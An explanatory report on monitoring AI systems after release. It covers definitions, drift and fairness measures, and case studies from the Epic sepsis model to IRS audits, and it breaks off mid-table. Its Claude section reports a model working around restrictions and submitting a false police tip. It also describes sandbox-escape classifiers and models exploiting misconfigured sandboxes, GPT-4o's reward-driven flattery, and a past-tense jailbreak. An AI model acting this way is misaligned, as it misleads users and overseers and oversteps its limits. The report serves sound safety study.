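# Monitoring AI systems after release: how it is organised, who shares the work and what it has found

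## What is post-deployment monitoring, and why is testing before release not enough?

Post-deployment monitoring is the repeated or continuous measurement of an AI system after people start using it for real tasks. Developers commonly test a system before release, but each test happens at one time and uses data the testers chose. Monitoring lets the developer or the buyer check whether the results still hold a year later, for example in a hospital ward or a bank branch. Software engineers monitored ordinary programs long before modern AI, but those programs often crash or return an error message when they fail, whereas a faulty AI system may give slightly worse answers, or worse answers to some people than to others.

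### The system and the people around it

Monitoring needs to cover the whole AI system, not just the model inside it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents for definitions, and proposed their own. In their definitions, a model consists of trained parameters (the numbers that training sets) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses them). A system is the model plus other components, including an interface that takes in inputs and returns outputs. *Recital 97* of the EU AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, makes the same distinction.

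In a program that reads chest X-rays, the model turns an image into a score between 0 and 1. The system also includes the software that fetches the image, the cut-off above which a score triggers a warning, and the screen where a radiologist sees the warning. A hospital that raises the cut-off changes how many tumours the system misses without changing the model.

A court in China drew the same distinction in the AlienChat case, which Sun and colleagues recount. It convicted the developers of a chatbot application of producing obscene material, and placed the fault with them rather than with the underlying model because components they had added had drawn out the behaviour. The European Commission considers that AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps with little supervision, typically count as systems too, since they usually have some form of interface.

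A provider develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and a deployer uses the system in its own work. The legal definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, include providers who charge nothing and exclude people who use a system only privately. In the X-ray example, a software firm is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. The patient may not know that the system exists, but bears the consequences if it misses a tumour. The firm knows how it trained the model but seldom learns what happened to the patient, while the hospital can find out what happened but usually cannot inspect the model.

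### What counts as monitoring

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a very broad definition of post-deployment monitoring in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The report counts any type of measurement as monitoring, whether or not it is continuous. The post-deployment period begins once a system is at least partly in operation, so a trial on a single hospital ward would qualify. The definition covers only the system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out matters such as economic trends and the spread of AI.

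The categories come from workshops with practitioners and a review of existing literature. NIST held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 specialists from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 attendees. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme, and the team expanded the literature review from 23 papers to 87, largely by following citations. This method can show what experts think is worth monitoring, but not how often deployed systems go wrong. The work also focuses more on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, though its six categories fit older kinds of AI reasonably well. The examples below use an imagined customer-service chatbot for a shop.

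| Category | The question | An everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Staff check each week whether the chatbot states the refund rules correctly |
| Operations | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Engineers record how long customers wait for a reply on a busy Saturday |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and are its outputs of high quality? | The shop asks customers whether they understood the answer and knew that it came from software |
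| Security | Can attackers break or misuse it? | A security team looks for attempts to extract other customers' addresses |
| Compliance | Does it meet laws, standards and directives? | A lawyer checks that the chatbot still displays a notice the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Researchers ask whether older people get worse service as many shops adopt chatbots |

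Rao and colleagues concede that the categories overlap. Fairness, for example, has no row of its own and can fall under several. If the X-ray system misses more tumours in women than in men, that is a functionality fault, and it may also be a compliance fault if it breaches discrimination law. When a workshop participant asked how to tell whether certain groups suffer a disproportionate share of adverse events, the team filed the question under large-scale impacts.

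EU law uses a narrower term, "post-market monitoring", which covers only what providers do to collect and review experience from the use of their systems. Its stated purpose is to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. NIST's definition does not include this purpose, so an organisation that measures its systems but never acts on the results would still be monitoring them.

### Why a tested system fails later

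Tests before release sometimes miss faults that a system already has. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between test results and real-world behaviour the "evaluation gap". Many benchmarks (standardised tests for comparing AI systems) use multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly by using shortcuts. Testers also cannot think of everything. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense.

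Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. The models' benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues infer that some harms surface only during deployment. This goes slightly beyond what the experiment shows, since the researchers found the errors by testing for them, and a developer could in principle have done the same before release. But someone has to know which errors to test for, and real use often reveals them.

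A system can also change after it is tested. When the provider replaces the model behind a product or adds a feature, the old results describe a version no longer in use. Participants in the NIST workshops complained of having to keep up with rapid releases from vendors. The EU AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for changes that affect a system's compliance or alter its intended purpose. The term excludes changes that the provider foresaw in the original assessment, though such a change may still matter a good deal to one hospital's patients.

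The users may also differ from the people the developer had in mind. One workshop participant remarked that it "changes the stakes" whether users are children, doctors or carers of the elderly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically, so there is often nothing to test against. Using a system can also change how people behave. A radiologist who has come to trust the X-ray software may look less carefully at the images it passes as clear and miss more tumours, even though the software performs exactly as before.

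Lastly, the world changes while the system stays the same. This is called drift, and statisticians classify it by which part of the data has changed. In the definitions below, *x* stands for the inputs, *y* for the correct answer and *p* for probability. The definitions come from *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025).

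In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, *p(x)*, changes, while the relation between inputs and answers, *p(y|x)*, stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. The correct label for a pedestrian is the same in the dark, but the model fails because it has only learned what pedestrians look like in daylight.

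In label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common (*p(y)* changes), but cases and non-cases each look the same as before. The standard example is flu in winter and summer. Suppose a system catches 90% of flu cases and wrongly flags 10% of people without flu. Among 1,000 winter patients, 200 of whom have flu, it flags 180 people with flu and 80 without, so 69% of its warnings are right. In summer, only 50 in 1,000 patients have flu. The system flags 45 people with flu and 95 without, so only 32% of its warnings are right. Its error rates are the same in both seasons, but a doctor who trusts a warning as much in summer as in winter will usually be wrong.

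In concept drift, the inputs stay the same but their relation to the right answer changes. For example, if doctors lower the blood pressure at which they diagnose hypertension from 140 to 130, a patient with a reading of 135 who was previously considered healthy now has hypertension. A system trained on the old diagnoses will still classify that patient as healthy.

These differences determine what monitoring can detect. A hospital can detect a change in inputs from its own records, but to detect concept drift it needs the ground truth, the correct answers to check the outputs against. Dolin and colleagues point out that these answers are often late, expensive or never available. In practice, different kinds of drift also usually occur together. Dolin and colleagues' test for a change in inputs assumes that the relation between inputs and answers has stayed the same, and they acknowledge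 that one typically cannot verify this without testing it directly.

### Safety and fairness as things to measure

Safety standards and the EU AI Act treat risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. Measuring how safe a system is therefore requires the number of harmful events, their severity, and the number of times people used the system. The number of uses matters because ten wrong doses in a thousand prescriptions is a thousand times the rate of ten in a million. Serious harm is often rare and slow to appear, so people who monitor a system often measure its errors instead. However, an error does not always cause harm, as when a radiologist catches a tumour that the software missed.

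Checking for fairness requires separate figures for each subgroup, a set of people who share a trait such as sex, ethnicity or age. There are four main measures. The selection rate is the share of a group that the system picks out, for example for a loan, a job interview or an arrest. The false negative rate is the share of true cases that the system misses, and the false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly flags. A score is calibrated by group if people with the same score have the same probability of the outcome, whichever group they belong to. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses this definition.

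A system can look equal on one of these and very unequal on another. Suppose a clinic's software picks patients for a follow-up appointment, and later records show who needed one. The counts are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Needed follow-up, flagged | 250 | 180 |
| Needed follow-up, not flagged | 250 | 20 |
| Did not need it, flagged | 50 | 120 |
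| Did not need it, not flagged | 450 | 680 |
| Selection rate | 30% | 30% |
| False negative rate | 50% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 15% |
| Share of flagged patients who needed follow-up | 83% | 60% |

The selection rates are identical, so the software would pass the four-fifths rule. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes this convention from US employment law, which treats a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's as evidence of adverse impact. Yet the software is five times as likely to miss patients who need follow-up in group A as in the other group. Calibration fails too, since a flagged patient has an 83% chance of needing follow-up in one group and a 60% chance in the other.

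*Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) notes that the selection rate ignores the ground truth and so masks differences in errors. Because it doesn't need the ground truth, the clinic can calculate it the same afternoon, but it can't calculate the other measures until someone knows who needed the appointment. Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, recommends comparing the groups' base rates, the share of true cases in each, before relying on equal selection rates.

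It is tempting to suppose that a better system would come out equal on every measure. Chouldechova showed that in general it cannot. Let *p* be a group's base rate, and let PPV (positive predictive value) be the share of flagged people who are true cases. The number of true cases flagged is *p* × (1 − FNR) for each person in the group, where FNR is the false negative rate. For every true case flagged there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing those false flags by the share of non-cases, 1 − *p*, gives the false positive rate, FPR:

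FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a system has the same PPV for two groups with different base rates, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be equal across the groups unless it makes no false positives. Chouldechova's case was COMPAS, a score that estimates whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones, and the company behind the score replied that its PPV was equal for both groups. Both claims were right. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. At those rates, equal PPV and equal false negative rates would make the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants.

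Using a different cut-off for each group can equalise their false positive rates. In a worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lowers the second group's cut-off to 0.30, so that both groups have a false positive rate of about 27%. However, two people with the same score can then get different decisions because they belong to different groups.

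Somebody therefore has to choose a criterion, and the best guide is how the system will be used. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, missed cases may matter most. When the decision is whether to detain someone, a false positive means holding a person who would not have offended. If a doctor reads the score and sets a single cut-off, the score must be calibrated to be usable. Chouldechova cautions that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, so a system can meet whichever criterion people choose and still do unfair harm through the way they use it.

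### Audits and incident reports

An audit is a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with a standard, policy or procedure. Insiders or an independent third party can carry it out. Incident reporting means documenting and sharing cases in which an AI system failed or people misused it in a potentially harmful way. Some schemes include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

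Participants at the NIST workshops asked, "What is the difference between monitoring and an audit?", and Rao and colleagues list the question as open. Their definition counts any measurement, so a one-off audit of a system in use could qualify as monitoring. Reserving the word for repeated measurement is more useful, because a single measurement cannot reveal a trend. An auditor who examines the X-ray system in March may go much deeper than any weekly chart, into the training data and the hospital's procedures, but cannot detect the effect of a scanner that the hospital installs in April.

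Incident reports can reveal that a fault exists, but they rarely come with a count of how often nothing went wrong, so they don't show how common the fault is. They are good at catching problems that no one thought to measure, but because they begin with an event that somebody noticed, they are poor at catching harm that is spread thinly over many people. If the share of tumours that the system misses in women rose from 10% to 15% over two years, there might be no single case that a radiologist would think to report.

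## What safety problems have been found after release?

### The Epic sepsis model

Finding a fault that is spread thinly across many cases requires counting them, as researchers at the University of Michigan did for the Epic Sepsis Model. This program estimates whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. It was released in 2018 by Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software is used by more than half of US hospitals and health systems. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes from data already in the record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

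Epic had built the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Its information sheet reported an AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

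Hundreds of hospitals had installed the model before anyone checked that figure properly in public. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that the check began at Michigan's health system, which had asked Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher there, to chair a committee on machine learning. Singh grew curious about vendors that disclosed little about how their tools performed. The health system already had a licence for the sepsis model, and its records showed which patients had later developed sepsis.

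*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with the records of 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them (7%). The AUC was 0.63. With the threshold at a score of 6, the model raised alerts for 6,971 patients (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the patients it flagged, 843 (about 12%) had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine eight patients to find one case. If staff had responded to every alert by looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have had to make 109 checks per case.

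Doctors gave timely antibiotics to 60% of the patients whom the model missed. A more important measure of a warning system is how often it flags patients whom the staff have overlooked. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. By the same figures, roughly 680 others got neither an alert nor timely treatment.

Epic disputed the conclusions. It argued that the researchers had set a low threshold, which produces more false alarms, and cited a study at a South Carolina health system that associated the model with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed even more cases, and the AUC does not depend on the threshold.

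Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figure probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that doctors had recognised, at the time they recognised it. It also used antibiotics as an input, and a doctor who orders antibiotics may already suspect an infection. Singh's team excluded scores from after the clinician intervened. He criticised Epic's definition as being of little use to a hospital, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study, which found that the model could not tell high-risk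 patients from low-risk ones before treatment began.

Epic started work on a second version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, so the study cannot have prompted the redesign. A spokesperson says in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that did not exist when Epic developed the first version. Each hospital can train the new version, released in 2022, on its own patients.

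Two large studies have evaluated the second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions at four health systems, with each hospital's threshold set so that the model caught 60% of cases. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version at a fifth health system. The table shows their results for Sepsis-3 beside the 2021 results, which used a different definition of sepsis.

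| Evaluation | Version | Patient encounters | AUC | Cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong, Otles and colleagues | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 60% (fixed) | 7% to 14% |
| Wong, Currey and colleagues | 2 | 227,091 | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% (fixed) | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |

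The second version performed better than the first at all four health systems. However, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at one of them and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results. The new version also gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour until a blood count is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases fell within that period, and the evaluation excluded them.

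Testing a model that is already in use can also overstate its accuracy. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which Sepsis-3 treats as signs of a suspected infection, so the alert may be counted as correct partly because of the orders it prompted. Dutta and colleagues avoided this by having the software store its scores without showing them to staff. The AUC was still 0.89, which suggests that the effect elsewhere was not large. False alarms remain common, as staff would have to examine about nine patients to find each true case.

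Many hospitals have not switched to the second version. In August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using it, and more than 100 organisations still using the first. Michigan's hospital ran its alerts on the first version until November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their results.

### ChatGPT's flattery

Epic's fault lasted for years partly because individual alerts looked normal. Users noticed a problem much sooner in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Within days they complained that the chatbot had started flattering them, a behaviour usually called sycophancy. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, reported by Bloomberg, in which someone posing as a person with an eating disorder asked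 for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT supplied them.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail the checks the update had been through. Results from offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users on the old one. The users given the new model seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each model before launch, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

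None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, but in this case the user was the person at risk. Managers therefore had to weigh good test results against a few testers' unease, and they went with the results. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

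The A/B test was unlikely to catch the fault. It relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and how much people used the product, and a model that has learned to win approval too easily will look better on a test that counts approval. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals, the scores that steer a model during training. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

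OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Staff monitored early usage, user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday they had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation, to soften the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty update was live for four to five days in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how many conversations it affected, so the scale of any harm is unknown.

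After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the A/B results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for volunteers and promised to announce even small updates. These changes address both the missing test and how the company decided to launch, which seems right, given that human testers had noticed something beforehand. They do not show that the underlying tendency is gone. Researchers who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted there was an easy fix and thought fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

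GPT-4o itself lasted almost another year. OpenAI withdrew it when it released GPT-5, then brought it back after some paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred it. The company removed it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to software developers. Keegan's *OpenAI shuttering 4o model due to sycophancy* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had been unable to control the model's potentially dangerous effects on users. By then, a California judge had consolidated 13 lawsuits alleging harm from ChatGPT. The lawsuits concern ChatGPT more broadly, not only the few days in April, and do not in themselves establish that it caused harm.

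### Waymo cars and school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes slowed or stopped for such a bus and then drove past it.

Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week. Such a total is little evidence of how the cars handle one uncommon situation. When the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025, it saw the mileage as a reason for concern, because earlier incidents of the same sort were likely over so many miles.

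The problem came to light in September, when an Atlanta television station broadcast video of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. The news led the Austin Independent School District in Texas to check its own recordings. Its buses carry cameras that film vehicles passing an extended stop arm, so that police can pursue the drivers. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times* quotes the district's assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, who said that no bus driver had reported the Waymo cars. The district's video showed them passing stopped buses as early as the first week of classes in August.

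In a November letter to Waymo, Austin ISD counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, about one and a half a week. In one, a car drove past a bus moments after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road. Waymo had told the district in a letter on 5 November that software updates were in place, but the district said five of the 19 violations came after that letter.

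Waymo told regulators that it finished updating every affected car on 17 November. On 1 December, one of its cars passed a bus that had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute. Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. For self-driving cars, a recall can mean a software update, and this one referred to the update already installed in November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo thought the fix was sufficient and believed its cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo declined the district's request to stop operating while students were travelling. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

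The recall covered software released from 20 August 2025 up to, but not including, the release of 5 November. The defect as Waymo described it was therefore live for eleven weeks, but the violations went on for longer, so the duration of the fault depends on how it is defined.

An incident on 12 January 2026 suggests one reason why. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and recommends improvements, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A Waymo car with nobody inside correctly stopped for a bus in Austin. Its software then asked a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Because the failure involved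 the assistant as well as the car, an update to the driving software alone might not have prevented it. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause of this or the other Austin incidents.

Five other vehicles also passed the bus that morning, so Waymo may be right that its cars do better than people. But a count of violations isn't enough to show this without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass a bus in the same circumstances. Philip Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety, was sceptical of the comparison. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he counts two failed fixes and asks whether a company alone should decide if its cars stay on the road. Waymo could, for instance, have put safety drivers in the cars or kept the cars away from buses that can be tracked online.

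On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its first investigation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall fix worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after Waymo said the fix was complete. The public filing does not give the total number of incidents, but it is probably much higher than the number of violations Austin had made public by January, because most of those came before the fix.

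The later incidents suggest that the update did not solve the problem. They don't show that it made the cars worse, because NHTSA was looking for incidents by then and was more likely to count them. Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, though few school buses run in summer, and a car can illegally pass a bus without getting a ticket. The recall filing reported no collisions.

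### Claude on real websites

In the fourth case, an AI model affected outsiders while its developer was testing it or using it internally, whereas Waymo's cars were in public service when they went wrong. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most of these incidents, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

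The best-known incident happened in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5, which had already been released, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little damage, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable" (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, October 2026).

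Tests exist to bring out bad behaviour, but they do so safely only if their effects stay inside the test, and promptly only if somebody reads the results. A police force that receives an invented tip cannot tell that it came from an evaluation. If the tip had been more convincing, officers might have spent those two months following it up.

Anthropic described the impact of the incidents as minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This cuts off direct access to outside websites, but it also makes the tests less realistic, because many customers use AI agents to do things on the internet.

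Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes two other safeguards. One is a classifier, a program that sorts activity into categories. When it detects a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The other is a search of recent evaluation transcripts for escapes. In tests that ran inside its sandbox tooling, software meant to wall a model off from other systems, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits outside resources. It did find that models had made use of badly configured sandboxes, without compromising anything outside them.

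These safeguards are aimed at models that cross a boundary. A model that testers have deliberately given internet access can fill in a public form without crossing one, so a monitor would have to judge whether the action was appropriate. That judgment is harder to automate, which is one reason to keep the suspension until a better check exists.

### Who found each fault, and why

Outsiders found the faults in the sepsis model and the Waymo cars. OpenAI's users and staff noticed the flattery at nearly the same time, and Anthropic disclosed its models' actions itself. These cases don't show how discoveries are split between developers and outsiders in general, because a developer that quietly finds and repairs a fault has little reason to publish it, whereas researchers and television stations routinely publish what they find.

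In both cases the evidence came from a source independent of the developer. Singh's team had records of which patients became ill, used a definition of sepsis that did not rest on billing codes alone, and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Austin's school district had cameras installed to catch human drivers. Independence mattered because the developer's own measurements could contain the same mistake as the system. Epic had judged its model against sepsis that doctors had already recognised. In the January incident in Austin, Waymo's remote assistant had answered that there was no school bus with active signals, so a search of the company's records for cars that ignored an active school bus could easily have missed this one.

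OpenAI had no independent record of this kind, and its A/B test had the same weakness. The company still found the fault quickly because anyone who reads a reply can see flattery, and because complaints from all over the world reach one company. It could also reverse the change for everybody at once. By contrast, patients whom the sepsis model missed could not complain about an alert that never appeared, and each of Epic's customers had to decide whether to change versions.

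Only Anthropic was in a good position to find out what had happened with the false police tip. The police had the message, but Anthropic held the record of how Claude came to send it. Outside scrutiny works well when the harm leaves traces that outsiders can interpret, as it did on the streets of Austin. When the only informative trace is a developer's private log, the public depends on the developer to read it and tell others what it found.

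## What fairness problems have been found after release?

A taxpayer can't tell from an audit letter whether the tax agency audits Black people more often than others. To find out, someone has to compare the results for many taxpayers and know, or estimate, each person's race.

### A health-risk score that predicted cost

Many US health systems offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used example of this software at a large teaching hospital. The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically identified those in the top 3% for extra help.

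The researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score, using records of each patient's score, diagnoses, test results and costs. The records covered 6,079 patients who described themselves as Black and 43,539 who described themselves as white. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients' blood pressure and diabetes were also less well controlled.

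The software predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. It did not use race. But Black patients had less access to care, and their care cost about $1,800 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

The score predicted cost well. Black and white patients with equal scores went on to cost about the same, so comparing the software's predictions with later spending would not have revealed a problem. Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model had a similar weakness, because Epic judged the model against the cases that doctors had recognised.

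To estimate the effect on patients, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The researchers then approached the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million insured patients. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Together they built a new score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This test used stored data, so it does not show how many health systems adopted a changed score or whether more Black patients got help as a result.

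### Tax audits in the United States

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, does not record taxpayers' race or use it to select returns for audit. Stanford HAI's *IRS Disproportionately Audits Black Taxpayers* explains how researchers were still able to study racial differences in audits. On his first day in office in 2021, President Biden ordered federal agencies to assess how their programmes affected racial equity. Treasury economists then gave a Stanford team access to anonymised tax records.

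*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for the tax year 2014. It estimated each taxpayer's race from name and neighbourhood, and reported a range to allow for errors in those estimates. The IRS audited 0.54% of all returns. The rate for Black taxpayers was 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate for everyone else, a gap of 0.81 to 1.34 percentage points, which implies that the IRS audited roughly 1.2% to 1.7% of Black taxpayers and 0.4% of others.

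Part of the explanation is the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that the government pays through the tax system. The IRS audits claimants more often than most other taxpayers, and Black taxpayers are more likely to claim the credit. But even among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. When the researchers divided claimants into ten bands by the amount of tax they had under-reported, Black claimants had higher audit rates in every band, so differences in under-reporting do not explain the gap.

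Finding the cause was difficult because the IRS normally learns whether a return is accurate only by auditing it, but it also audits some randomly chosen taxpayers for research. Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these research audits to simulate different ways of selecting returns. The main IRS programme for auditing claimants looks for overclaimed refundable credits, which the government pays even to people who owe no tax. A simulated system with the same goal selected Black claimants at higher rates than other claimants, while one that aimed to find the most unreported tax of any kind selected them at lower rates.

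The two goals lead to audits of different people. The claimants who under-report the most tax are disproportionately non-Black and tend to have substantial business income, which they hide so that they appear poor enough to qualify for the credit. A system that counts only overclaimed credits gives them low priority, because much of what they owe is tax on the hidden income. Returns from Black claimants appear more likely to break the rules on who may claim a child, which leads to larger corrections to the credit. The prediction model probably also widened the gap in audit rates, because that gap was larger than the difference in overclaiming would explain.

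The choice of goal was therefore a large part of the problem, but changing it would raise the IRS's costs because audits of business income are more expensive. In the simulations, though, those audits also uncovered more unreported tax. The IRS conducts about 70% of its audits by post, which is cheap for the agency but hard on poor households. It typically freezes a low-income taxpayer's refund during the audit, and generally disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time.

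In September 2023, IRS commissioner Danny Werfel told Congress that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits focused on the Earned Income Tax Credit and some other refundable credits. This should narrow the gap in audit rates between Black taxpayers and all others. But if the IRS ran fewer of these audits and still selected people in the same way, the ratio between the audit rates of Black claimants and other claimants would stay the same. The study covers tax years only up to 2018, so it can't show what effect the change had. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's equity order, which contained the requirement that had prompted the study.

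### Facial recognition searches by UK police

British police use facial recognition to compare a picture of an unknown suspect, such as a security camera image, with photographs taken of people in custody. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports around 25,000 searches of the Police National Database a month, against about 19 million photographs. The software returns a list of possible matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer must then check them and look for other evidence.

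The Home Office commissioned the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute, to test the software, and published the results in December 2025. NPL's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photographs of 401 volunteers, who had stated their own ethnicity, and about 180,000 custody photographs, balanced by sex and ethnicity. The researchers ran 3,513 searches in which the volunteer had a photograph in the database and 3,914 in which the volunteer did not.

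Results depended on the match threshold, the similarity score a photograph needs before the software returns it. In the table, a false positive means the software returned at least one person even though the volunteer was not in the database.

| Volunteer | False positives at threshold 0.7 | False positives at 0.8 | True matches found at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 48.0% | 3.0% | 96.9% |
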